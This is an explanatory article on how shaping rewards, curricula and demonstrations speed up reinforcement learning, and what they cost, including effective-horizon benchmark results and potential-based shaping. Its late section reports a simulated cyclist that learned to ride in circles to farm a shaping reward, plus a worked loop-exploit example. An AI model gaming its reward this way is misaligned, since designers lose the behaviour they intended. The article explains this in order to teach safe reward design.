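# Shaping rewards, curricula and expert demonstrations in reinforcement learning, and what they cost

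## Why reinforcement learners are given help

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Unlike in supervised learning, where people label each training example with the right answer and the program learns to reproduce the labels, nobody shows it the correct action. Engineers use reinforcement learning to play games and control robots, and since 2022 they have also used it at scale to train large language models (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*).

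A reinforcement learner improves by doing more of what earned reward, so it needs to earn some before it can improve, and on many tasks the reward comes only with success. Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) observe in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* that the beginning is often the hardest part, because a learner with no earlier data has to find its first reward by chance. Engineers usually shorten this stage by adding smaller rewards along the way, putting easier tasks first, or starting the learner off with examples of someone doing the task well.

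### States, actions and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, describes it as a loop between a learner and its environment, which is everything outside the learner. At each time step the learner observes the current situation, or *state*, and picks an *action*. The environment then returns a reward and a new state. For a robot arm that moves objects, the states might be its joint angles and speeds, the actions the voltages on its motors, and the reward +1 for each object it puts in place. For chess the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or any position before the end of the game.

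An *episode* is one complete attempt, such as a single game. The learner's aim is to maximise its *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, and most methods weight that sum so that later rewards count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far into the future rewards matter appreciably, a span called the discount horizon. A reward that arrives on the twentieth step counts for 83% of its full value when γ is 0.99, but about 14% when γ is 0.9.

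A *policy* is the rule by which the learner chooses an action in each state, and it may be probabilistic. The *value function* of a policy gives the expected return from each state when the learner follows that policy. A *Q-value* is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. A learner with the Q-values of the best policy would only need to pick the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

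The learner has to estimate Q-values from experience. After every step, Q-learning, a standard method, moves its estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in the next state, so information about a reward spreads backwards from the states near it. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly, changing the probability of each action according to the return that followed. With either approach, the learner must keep trying actions it does not yet prefer. The simplest way to do this, called ε-greedy, is to take the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random action with some small probability ε.

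A *sparse reward* comes rarely, typically once, when the learner completes the task, while a *dense reward* comes at many steps. Language models are usually trained with sparse rewards. Yang and colleagues describe text generation as reinforcement learning in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or fragment of a word), and the reward is normally zero until the response ends and something scores it, for instance by checking the final answer.

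### A walk of N steps

A toy problem shows how difficult sparse rewards can make learning. A learner must complete N steps in a row, choosing between two actions at each. One action moves it to the next step and the other ends the attempt. The correct action can differ from step to step, and the learner is not told in advance which it is. The only reward is 1, given for completing the last step.

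Researchers call this a combination lock. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces it back at least to work by Koenig and Simmons. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses the version just described, and *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) begins its experiments with a variant in which a wrong action sends the learner back to the start.

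A learner that picks actions at random completes a walk of N steps with probability (1/2)^N. For N = 20, that is one attempt in 1,048,576. Half of all attempts end at the first step, and only about one in a thousand gets past the tenth. Even after 2²⁰ attempts, the chance of having had no success is about 37%. Each extra step doubles the expected number of attempts. At a thousand attempts a second, the first success takes about 17 minutes on average for a walk of 20 steps and about 35 years for a walk of 40.

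An ordinary learner learns nothing from the attempts that fail before its first reward. Suppose a Q-learner starts with every Q-value at zero. After each action, it updates its estimate using the reward and the best Q-value in the next state. Both are zero, so the estimate stays at zero. An action that ends the attempt therefore gets the same Q-value as one that correctly moves it forward. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* makes this point for its own version of the lock, where no Q-value changes until the learner happens on the rewarded path. With all the estimates tied, an ε-greedy learner keeps choosing at random. Uchendu and colleagues use this argument to show that such a learner needs at least 2^N attempts in expectation to see its first reward.

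Switching to a policy-gradient method does not help, because each update is proportional to a return and the returns are all zero. *Curious Explorer* (2021) describes the same failure on a similar walk with four actions per state, one leading forward and three leading a step back. It rates a depth of 5 as very easy and depths of 10 and 20 as hard.

Learning speeds up after the first success, but how much depends on the method. If one success raises the probability of the right action from 0.50 to 0.55 at each of the 20 steps, the chance of completing the whole walk rises nearly sevenfold, so the second success comes much sooner than the first, and the third sooner still. Plain Q-learning is slower because the first success changes only the estimate for the last step. The learner must reach the last step again by chance before the estimate for step 19 changes, then reach step 19 again before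 the estimate for step 18 changes, and so on. This takes about two million attempts in total, half of them to reach the first success.

A learner that explores with direction can avoid needing an exponential number of attempts. Suppose it records which actions it has tried in which states, treats every untried action as if it might lead to the full reward, and heads for the nearest one. It makes at most one mistake per step, so it completes the 20-step walk within 21 attempts, without help. This is the principle of optimism, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* proves that suitable versions of it keep the number of attempts polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps. The record works because the walk has only 20 states and the learner recognises each one when it returns. A robot looking through a camera, however, hardly ever sees exactly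 the same image twice. It would need to estimate how unsure it is about each new image, and Uchendu and colleagues note that such estimates can be hard to get from neural networks. Learners like this robot can therefore still benefit a good deal from help.

Most real tasks are also easier than the walk. How much easier depends on their effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead a learner must search exhaustively before it can use random play to identify the best action.

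### Three kinds of help

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) defines shaping as adding an extra term F, the *shaping reward*, to the task's own reward R, so that the learner trains on R + F while its designers still judge it by R alone. On the walk, F could be a reward of 0.1 for each step the learner survives. Half of all first attempts would then earn something, and a Q-learner could learn the right action at step 1, then at step 2, and so on. If it makes no random moves on steps it has already learned, it should complete the walk after about 21 attempts.

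A *curriculum* keeps the reward the same but changes the task or the starting point, usually from easy to hard. The learner might practise on a walk of 5 steps before one of 10. In a *reverse curriculum* on a 20-step walk, the learner starts at step 20, where a random move has an even chance of earning the full reward. Once it has learned that move, it starts from step 19, and so on back to the beginning. Each stage takes about two attempts, so all 20 take about 40. In an *automatic curriculum*, an algorithm sets the order and adjusts it according to the learner's results.

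A reverse curriculum requires somebody to start the learner partway through the task, at step 20 for example, which is often easy in a simulator but may be impossible with a physical robot. Uchendu and colleagues avoid this problem with a second policy, the guide, which need not be very good at the task. The guide acts for the first part of each episode and then hands over to the learner, and the handover comes earlier as the learner improves. They prove that the amount of experience needed then grows polynomially with the length of the task, provided that the guide visits the states that the best policy visits. Formally, the best policy may reach no state more than C times as often as the guide does, and their bound on the learner's error grows in proportion to C.

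That condition is hard to meet on the walk. A guide that chooses at random reaches step 20 once in 524,288 attempts, so C is at least 524,288 and the guarantee is very weak. For C to be 10, the guide would have to make the first 19 choices correctly in at least one attempt out of ten, so it would already have to be close to solving the task. The condition is easier to meet on tasks where many different sequences of actions pass through the same states.

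*Demonstration-based initialisation* changes the initial policy. A *demonstration* is a record of an expert, human or machine, doing the task. Engineers first train a policy to imitate the demonstrations, by supervised learning, and only then let reinforcement learning take over, with the task's own reward. The imitation can be fairly poor and still save a great deal:

| Chance of the right action at each step | Attempts per success on the 20-step walk |
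|---|---|
| 50% (random play) | 1,048,576 |
| 60% | about 27,000 |
| 80% | about 87 |
| 90% | about 8 |

The learner can also lose this head start, because imitation gives it a policy but no value estimates. Many value-based systems train two parts together, an actor that holds the policy and a critic that estimates values. When Uchendu and colleagues paired an actor that had already reached medium performance with an untrained critic, performance fell because training on the critic's poor early estimates erased what the actor had learned.

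Engineers often combine these kinds of help, and the kinds can overlap. The guide above, for example, could itself come from demonstrations, although its job is to supply starting points. "Shaping" can also refer loosely to nearly any assistance, but here it means an added reward. Bahrpeyma also limits the term to added rewards, and puts changes to the policy or to the distribution of tasks in a separate category.

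### What to achieve and how to achieve it

A reward of 1 at the end of the walk specifies the goal but leaves the learner to find the way there. A list of the 20 right actions would give it the solution. Such a list is *task knowledge*, which is information about how to solve a particular task, as opposed to what counts as solving it.

Each kind of help supplies a different amount of this knowledge. A demonstration contains the actions themselves. The reward for surviving a step and the reverse curriculum don't specify any actions, but their designer has to know which states lie on the way to the goal. Those states are obvious on the walk, since the steps come in order. They are much less obvious in most tasks worth automating, and designers can be wrong about them.

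*Finite Markov Decision Processes* argues that the reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A chess program rewarded for taking pieces might find ways to take them even when doing so loses the game. The chapter recommends putting prior knowledge into the initial policy or the initial value function instead. One reason to agree is that later training on the true reward can correct a bad starting policy, whereas a bad reward keeps misdirecting the learner for as long as it is in place.

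Dense rewards need not contain a solution, however. The same chapter gives the example of rewarding a walking robot in proportion to its forward motion, which is dense but also more or less what the designer wants. Another example is a reward of −1 for every time step a learner spends in a maze, which encourages speed without revealing the route. Whether such a reward is harmless depends on the task. If a reward of −1 were added to each step of the 20-step walk, a learner that completed it would have a return of −19 and one that failed at once would have a return of −1, so the best policy would be to fail at once. In the variant that sends the learner back to the start after a mistake, failing does not let it avoid the penalty, so penalizing almost every move does no harm.

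Task knowledge can make a result look more like general learning than it is. A finished system does not show which parts of its skill came from experience and which came from its designers. Someone who sees only the performance may credit all of it to the learning algorithm, and then expect it to do as well on a task for which nobody has demonstrations, a sensible curriculum or a good idea of what progress looks like.

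Help can also make the learned policy worse. An added reward may give the learner the wrong objective, as the penalty per step does on the walk. The policy may work only under the conditions that the help covered. A learner that starts from human play may settle near the human level when it could have done better by itself. People also have to record the demonstrations, tune the rewards and design the stages, which can take a lot of skilled labour.

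## How far ahead a learner must search: 155 benchmark tasks measured

The 20-step walk is about as hard as a task of its length can be, yet learners that explore at random master many video games with much longer episodes. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) propose a measure of difficulty, the effective horizon, to explain this difference and predict which tasks such learners can solve. It can be computed from a complete map of the task, then recomputed with a shaping reward added or with an imitation policy in place of random play. Comparing the results gives an estimate of how much learning each kind of help should save.

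### Searching a few steps, then playing at random

The measure comes from a deliberately simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP. It works on deterministic tasks, in which the same actions from the same start always have the same result. A solution to such a task is just a list of T actions, where T is the length of an episode, and GORP builds the list one action at a time. It has two settings, a search depth k and a number of repetitions m. To choose the first action, it goes through four steps:

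1. It lists every possible sequence of k actions. With A actions to choose from at each step, there are A^k of them.
2. It plays each sequence m times from the start, each time finishing the episode with random actions. Each random finish is a *rollout*.
3. It averages the m returns for each sequence and finds the sequence with the highest average.
4. It keeps the first action of that sequence and throws the rest away.

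To choose the second action, it replays the first and repeats the procedure from there, and so on to the end of the episode.

The cost is easy to count. GORP makes T choices, and each choice takes A^k × m episodes of T steps, so the total is T²A^k m steps. Any m can be written as A^(log_A m), which turns the total into T²A^(k + log_A m). Let m_k be the smallest number of rollouts with which GORP, searching k steps deep, finds the best policy at least half the time. The effective horizon is then

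H = min over k of (k + log_A m_k)

and GORP with its best settings needs T²A^H steps. In the worst case, any algorithm may need about T × A^T/2 steps, because it may have to try half of all the possible action sequences. The effective horizon H thus takes the place of the full length T in the exponent, and if H is much smaller than T the saving is enormous.

The number of rollouts depends mostly on how clearly random play separates the best action from the others. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, apart from a logarithmic factor, it is enough for m to be about

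Q × V* / Δ²

at the hardest decision on the best path. Here Q is the value of an action when random play follows it, V* is the value of the state under the best policy, and Δ is the gap in Q between the best action and the runner-up. If Q and V* stay the same, halving the gap quadruples the rollouts. A designer can widen such gaps through the choice of reward. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, recommend rewards that make the best action easy to tell from the rest and that require less looking ahead.

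### Four examples

In the paper's first example, a single sequence of actions earns a reward of 1 and every other sequence earns nothing. The walk is such a task, with A = 2 and T = 20. If GORP searches one step deep, random play completes the other 19 steps once in 524,288 tries after the right first action, and never after the wrong one. GORP therefore needs hundreds of thousands of rollouts per action, so log₂ m is about 19 and H is about 20. Searching deeper does not help, because each extra step halves the number of rollouts needed per sequence but doubles the number of sequences, so the effective horizon remains about as long as the task.

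Now suppose that every correct action earns a reward of 1. The right first action always earns at least 1 and the wrong one always earns 0, so one rollout of each is enough to tell them apart. H is therefore 1, and GORP solves the walk in 40 attempts, with one rollout for each of the two actions at each of the 20 steps. The general formula gives a slightly more conservative estimate of about 1 + log_A T, which still grows very slowly with the task length T.

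In the third example the rewards are the same, but they all arrive at the end of the episode. H is as short as before, because GORP uses only the total return of each attempt and the totals have not changed. The task is therefore easier than the first, although in both the learner receives nothing until the last step. People often call a reward "sparse" both when it comes late and when random attempts hardly ever earn it, but only the second property makes a task hard for GORP. A single score at the end can be easy to learn from if it gives credit for partial progress.

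The last example is a real game, the first 50 steps of Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. The three actions are up, down and stay. At the decision that determines the bound, going up and then playing at random earns 0.136 points on average, staying put earns 0.118 and going down earns 0.116. The best action ranks first under random play, but by a small margin, so GORP needs many rollouts to identify it reliably. The formula gives an H of at most 10.2, and a tighter calculation lowers this to 8.1, or roughly 2,400 rollouts per action. GORP took about 5 million steps, whereas trying half of all 50-step sequences would take more than 10²⁵. Laidlaw and colleagues also ran two standard neural-network learners. PPO, a policy-gradient method, needed about 330,000 steps, and DQN, a version of Q-learning, needed about 40,000.

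Other games have much longer effective horizons. The estimate for Breakout is 4.1 for the first 10 steps, 13 for the first 30 and 87 for the first 100. PPO and DQN both found the best possible play for 10 and 20 steps, but neither did for 30 or more. The number of actions matters as well as H. In the first 15 steps of Montezuma's Revenge, a game notorious for its rare rewards, H is at most 8.2, but the player has 18 actions, and 18 to the power 8.2 is about 20 billion.

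### The BRIDGE tasks

Computing H for a real benchmark requires a table of what every action leads to in every state. For most benchmarks, nobody knew even the number of states, so Laidlaw and colleagues wrote a program to enumerate them and built BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic tasks. It contains 67 tasks from Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a set of computer-generated arcade games) and 33 tasks from MiniGrid (small grid worlds with keys, doors and obstacles). Some had over 100 million states. To keep the tables manageable, they let the player act only about twice a second in most of the Atari games and cut episodes to between 10 and 200 steps, so the Atari tasks cover only the openings of games.

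They then trained PPO and DQN on each task for up to five million steps, and counted a learner as successful only if it reached the highest possible return. PPO succeeded on 95 tasks and DQN on 117.

In 104 of the 155 tasks, a player can act perfectly by always choosing the action with the highest expected return if all later actions are random. Random play is a poor strategy, but it can still show which action is best. A move towards the goal, for example, makes reaching it more likely even if every later move is random. PPO solved 80 of these 104 tasks and 15 of the other 51.

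The next table shows how well several measures rank the tasks by the number of steps each learner needed. A rank correlation of 1 means the measure puts the tasks in exactly the right order, and 0 means it is no use for ordering them.

| Measure of difficulty | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Planning window (steps of exhaustive search needed, ignoring all later rewards) | 0.69 | 0.58 |
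| Covering length (random episodes needed to try every action in every state) | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| States × actions × steps | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Worst case for that number of actions and steps | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The number of steps PPO needs on a task has a correlation of 0.77 with the number DQN needs, so the effective horizon predicts either one about as well as running the other algorithm does. Its estimates of the number of steps are rough, typically wrong by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN. The correlations leave out every task that the learner failed to solve. A cut-off based on the effective horizon correctly predicts success or failure for 86% of tasks with either learner. That is a clear improvement for PPO, where the next best measure is right for 75%. For DQN, two of the other measures reach 85%, and always predicting success would be right for about 75%.

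The measure also holds to some extent on full-length games, which GORP can play even though they can't be tabulated. In half-hour episodes of seven Atari games, GORP did better than both PPO and DQN in two games, and better than one of them in three more.

### Predicting how much help saves

Useful help should lower the learner's effective horizon, H. In the walk, a reward for each correct step cuts H from about 20 to 1. Imitation lowers H by improving the rollouts. If a policy trained on demonstrations picks the right action 80% of the time, it completes the last 19 steps about once in 70 tries, and H falls to about 7.

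To test such predictions on real benchmarks, Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of the 33 gridworlds. Each shaping reward was the change, from one state to the next, in one of three scores: closeness to the goal (ignoring obstacles), the number of open doors, or the number of objects the learner had picked up. Shaping rewards of this form leave the best policy unchanged. For each version, they computed how much the shaping should change the number of steps needed and compared this with the observed change.

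They also started PPO from pre-trained policies on 82 of the Atari and Procgen tasks. The Atari policies imitated recordings of human play, and the Procgen policies came from training on 500 other levels. Here they recomputed the effective horizon with the pre-trained policy doing the rollouts. The correlations between predicted and observed changes were as follows:

| Measure | Shaping, PPO | Shaping, DQN | Pre-trained policy, PPO |
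|---|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Planning window | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Covering length | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.36 |

The zero correlations come from measures whose values are the same with or without the help. The effective horizon is the only one of the five that responds to both kinds of help, which counts in its favour. But its correlations for shaping are modest, and for DQN the planning window's correlation is twice as high. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the shaping predictions as accurate, which seems to overstate their quality.

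The effective horizon did even worse at predicting the size of the changes. A measure that ignores the reward in effect predicts that shaping will change nothing. That prediction was typically off by a factor of 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN, whereas the effective horizon was typically off by factors of 2.4 and 12. So in at least half of the comparisons, shaping changed the amount of training PPO needed by no more than a factor of 1.3. With the pre-trained policies, predicting no change was typically off by a factor of 2.2, and the effective horizon by 2.7.

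The effects may be small partly because of the choice of tasks. The shaping comparison includes only gridworlds that the learner solved both with and without shaping, because the ratio can't be computed otherwise. This excludes any task the learner could solve only with shaping, which is where shaping would matter most.

### The reward horizon

Twenty years earlier, *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) had explained shaping in similar terms. Its *reward horizon* is roughly the number of decisions a learner must make before it gets accurate feedback. A task has a reward horizon of H if two conditions hold in the states that the best policy visits. First, a learner can find the best first action by comparing all the ways of acting for H steps, counting only the rewards within those steps. Second, the differences in reward between these ways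 of acting are large enough, relative to the noise, to detect in a reasonable number of trials.

They give an algorithm whose learning time grows exponentially with the reward horizon but otherwise depends on how many states good play visits, not on how many the task contains. On this account, a shaping reward helps by bringing informative feedback closer to the decision it concerns, and each step it removes from the horizon cuts learning time by a constant factor.

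Laud and DeJong tested the idea on a simulated two-legged walker that took about 30 actions per episode. They started with a shaping reward that already worked well and delayed it by different amounts, then counted the episodes an ordinary Q-learner needed before it walked 11 metres on average:

| When the shaping reward arrived | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| Every 5 actions | 2,700 |
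| Every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| Never | 7,000 |

In *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Laud (2004) reports that shorter reward horizons also sped up learning in a gridworld with random events.

The reward horizon and the effective horizon treat delayed rewards differently. If the walk gives one point per correct step but withholds the points until the end, its reward horizon is 20 and its effective horizon is 1. The walker experiment seems to support the reward horizon, because delay slowed the learner a great deal. However, the delayed versions gave the average of the shaping rewards in each interval, not their sum, so the total shaping reward was only a fifth or a fifteenth as large. This may account for part of the slowdown.

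The learning method probably matters too. GORP adds up whole returns, so the timing of a reward doesn't affect it, while Q-learning passes information back one step at a time. This could explain why the planning window, which leaves out later rewards much as the reward horizon does, better predicted how shaping affected DQN.

### Lowering the discount factor

An engineer can shorten the horizon more directly by lowering the discount factor, but by itself this makes the learner short-sighted. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, compensate with a *heuristic* h(s), which is a guess at the return the best policy would collect from state s onwards. The guess can come from an engineer's knowledge of the task or from records of earlier attempts. The learner then trains with a new reward and a new discount factor:

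new reward = r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)

new discount factor = λγ

Here s′ is the next state and λ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1. The learner faces the original task at λ = 1, while at λ = 0 it looks only one step ahead and relies on the heuristic for everything after that.

A discount factor of γ gives a horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. A mixing weight of λ = 0.9 lowers that discount factor to 0.891 and the horizon to about 9 steps. The method raises λ during training, so the heuristic matters less as the learner gains experience.

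The price is bias. Cheng and colleagues prove that the learner's shortfall from the best possible return is the sum of two terms. One, the regret, comes from not having fully solved the shortened task. The other, the bias, comes from the difference between the shortened task and the real one. A smaller λ makes the regret easier to reduce but gives errors in the heuristic more influence. If the heuristic is wrong by at most ε in any state (adding a constant to it everywhere does no harm), the bias is at most

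((1 − λγ)/(1 − γ))² × ε

With the numbers above, this is about 119ε. When each reward lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, so the guarantee is worthless if the heuristic is off by even one point. A better guarantee holds for pessimistic heuristics, whose estimates are no higher than the return some actual policy could achieve.

A corridor of ten states illustrates the danger. A small reward lies near the start in one direction, and a better total lies in the other, beyond a penalty. With the discount factor halved and no heuristic, the learner settles for the nearby reward. If the values of this short-sighted policy are used as the heuristic, the learner still fails to find the best policy at λ = 0.5. The values of a *random* policy lead it to the best policy at the same λ, although random play earns less from the starting state than the short-sighted policy does. As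 in BRIDGE, random play is useful for comparing actions even where it performs poorly.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the method on simulated robots. In one task, an arm had to reach a target and received a reward of −1 at every step until it got there. SAC, a standard learner, struggled with this task both on its own and when they turned the heuristic into a potential-based shaping reward, which leaves the best policies unchanged. It learned much faster with the shortened horizon. The method also helped on the other robots, though only slightly on one of them, and on another the learner may have settled on a worse solution.

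Potential-based shaping did worse in these experiments than no shaping. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because it changes the scale of the rewards, to which SAC is sensitive, and leaves the learner planning over the full horizon. Potential-based shaping therefore doesn't necessarily speed up learning, even though it is guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Bahrpeyma makes the same distinction, and cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko (2025) in which adding a constant to the score changed how well potential-based shaping worked.

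Long horizons can also hinder learning when there is no exploration. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) examines offline reinforcement learning, where the learner works only from a fixed record of past experience. Errors in its Q-values accumulate as they pass back from step to step, and larger networks did not solve the problem.

### Ruling out parts of the task

Most comparisons so far have been with learners that explore at random. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) study what shaping adds for a learner that already explores by optimism, the strategy that solves the walk within 21 attempts. An optimistic learner may have to visit every state in case it holds something good, and shaping can identify states to skip.

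In their analysis, the designer supplies a rough value Ṽ for each state and a factor β such that the true value never exceeds βṼ. The learner caps its optimistic estimates at βṼ, so it soon stops trying an action if even this cap is lower than what it could get elsewhere, and it never explores states reachable only through that action. It also scales its bonuses for trying unfamiliar actions to Ṽ rather than to the largest possible return, so the bonuses fade sooner. As a result, the main term in their bound on the learner's losses depends on the number of states left after this pruning, which can be far smaller than the total.

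How much this saves depends on the task. If a learner starts in the middle of a maze and the shaping shows which side the goal is on, it can ignore the other half. Gupta and colleagues found a large gain in a simulated double corridor of this kind, but a much smaller one in a single corridor with the start at one end, where there was nothing to rule out. The walk is like the single corridor, so a reward for each step saves an optimistic learner almost nothing there. The saving also depends on the quality of the shaping. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.5 made little difference, but very loose values slowed the learner down, especially where only a few paths led to the goal.

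All of this assumes that a designer provides the shaping reward. A learner can also construct one from its own experience, but that does not help it find its first success. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) proves this for a toy task whose size depends on two numbers, n₁ and n₂. Setting both to 20 gives the following costs:

| What the learner has besides the task's own reward | Cost |
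|---|---|
| A learned shaping reward | at least 524,288 |
| A bonus for exploring | 840 |
| Both | at most 42 |

The learned reward is valuable once there is a success to learn from, and the bonus supplies that success.

### Chance, generalisation and harder benchmarks

BRIDGE contains only deterministic tasks with a small set of discrete actions, and the effective horizon ignores generalisation, where a learner applies what it learned in one state to another. For example, the effective horizon implies that learning to play 30 steps of the game Pong takes about 5 billion training steps. GORP took more than 80 million, but PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that the neural networks learned once how to hit the ball and reused that skill in every rally, whereas GORP had to work out each step separately.

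*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to tasks that involve chance. GORP fails on these because it relies on returning to exactly the same state repeatedly. The paper's algorithm, SQIRL, replaces GORP's averages with a neural network's predictions. It plays at random and trains the network to predict the return from the state and action. Its policy for the first step is to take the action with the highest predicted return. It then repeats this for each later step in turn. To search more than one step deep, it adds a few rounds of Q-value updates.

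They made the BRIDGE tasks unpredictable by giving the game a 25% chance at every step of repeating the previous action. In more than half of the tasks, choosing the best action according to random play still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return. The four algorithms solved the following numbers of tasks:

| Algorithm | Tasks solved, out of 155 |
|---|---|
| PPO | 96 |
| DQN | 76 |
| SQIRL | 69 |
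| GORP | 26 |

SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those on which both failed. The number of steps it needed correlated with PPO's at 0.83, while DQN's and PPO's correlated at only 0.48. This is good evidence that PPO succeeds largely on tasks where random exploration and a short search are enough. The comparison somewhat favours SQIRL, because its best depth and number of episodes were chosen separately for each task. The paper presents SQIRL as a tool for understanding other learners rather than a practical competitor.

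If PPO and DQN do well mainly on tasks with short effective horizons, then good results on popular benchmarks may be a poor guide to performance on harder problems. In *The Effective Horizon Challenge*, a 2025 workshop paper, Laidlaw, Khalil and colleagues argue that these benchmarks "may be easier to solve than intended". They assembled 43 new tasks with much longer effective horizons. The tasks otherwise look easy, with few states, short episodes, no randomness and shaped rewards. PPO found the best policy in 8 of them and DQN in 12, so shaped rewards were evidently not enough to make the tasks easy. By the logic of GORP, such rewards help only if a good first move leads to a noticeably higher total reward than a bad one when the rest of the play is random.

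## The bicycle that rode in circles, and rewards that cannot be farmed

A shaping reward can change which behaviour is best, which is worse than failing to speed up learning. The standard example is a simulated cyclist that Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained in the late 1990s at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen.

*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998) describes a program that first had to learn to keep a bicycle upright. At every time step, the program received the bicycle's angle of lean, the speed and acceleration of the lean, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars, then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight to one side. Its only feedback was a penalty when the bicycle fell over. In one run, none of the first 151 rides got further than 7 metres. After about 500 falls, on average, the program could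 stay up for 1,000 seconds. It needed no shaping for this, probably because a beginner falls soon after the mistake that causes the fall.

The second task was to ride to a particular place. A cyclist that can only just balance is unlikely to get there by chance, so Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded it for riding towards the goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998). At first they did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Each lap brought it 40 to 100 metres closer to a distant goal and then took it the same distance away. It was rewarded for the half of the lap that approached the goal and not penalised for the other half. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually trained it to reach the goal.

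### A road with four positions

In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a road with four positions and a goal at the end. Each move between positions, in either direction, gives a reward of −1, and the final move into the goal gives 100. From the first position, the best route is three moves forward and then the move into the goal, for a return of 97.

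Now suppose the designer adds a reward of 3 for each of the three forward moves. A forward move then earns −1 + 3 = 2, while a backward move still earns −1. The direct ride earns 106. But a rider that goes forward one position and back again gains 1 each time. After 107 round trips it has earned more than the direct ride, and it can continue forever, so the best policy is now never to reach the goal.

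That calculation leaves out discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, shuttling back and forth forever is worth only about 50, against 103 for riding to the goal, so the goal is still the better choice. With a discount factor of 0.999, shuttling is worth about 500, against 106. The same reward can therefore be safe or broken depending on how heavily the learner discounts future rewards. A bonus below 2 would also have been safe, since a round trip would then have a negative total reward, but a designer would have to notice the loop to know to keep the bonus that small.

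### The potential-based form

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that rules out all such loops at once. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its *potential*, and rewards the learner for the change in potential from each state s to the next state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the task's own discount factor. Progress earns a reward, and losing the same progress costs it back.

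The proof that this is safe is short. Take an attempt that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. Everything cancels except the two ends, and *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the result as

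shaped return = original return + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The learner's policy can't affect Φ(s₀), because the starting state comes before its first action. The other term goes to zero if the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the task does end, the designer can remove the term by setting the potential of every final state to zero. Either way, shaping changes the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, and a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is nearly optimal without it.

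On Klassen's road, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. A forward move still earns 2, but a backward move now loses 4, so a round trip loses 2, the same as without shaping. The shaping rewards add up to 9 on every ride that reaches the goal, however much it wanders. The goal's potential does not have to be zero here because all completed rides end in the same place.

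Ng and colleagues also showed that any shaping reward without this form changes the best policy in some task with the same states and actions. For example, suppose there is no discounting and two routes between the same two states collect different totals of shaping reward. Someone could then design a task in which the route with the smaller total is better, but by less than the difference in shaping reward, so the shaping would favor the worse route.

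Shaping rewards that are not potential-based can still be harmless. On the 20-step walk, for example, completing the walk is still the best policy when the agent gets a bonus of 0.1 for each step survived. But Bahrpeyma says that no form other than potential-based shaping is safe for all possible dynamics. A designer who knows enough about one task can use another form, but has to check that it is safe for that task.

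### The walk with a potential

On the walk, a natural potential is the fraction completed. After k correct steps it is k/20, and it returns to zero when an attempt ends, whether in success or failure. With no discounting, the shaped rewards are as follows:

- A correct action before the last step earns 0.05.
- A wrong action after k correct ones costs k/20, which is everything the learner has gained so far.
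- The last correct action earns the task's reward of 1 and gives back the accumulated 0.95, so it also earns 0.05.

A completed walk is still worth exactly 1 and a failed one exactly 0, but the learner now gets feedback on each action immediately.

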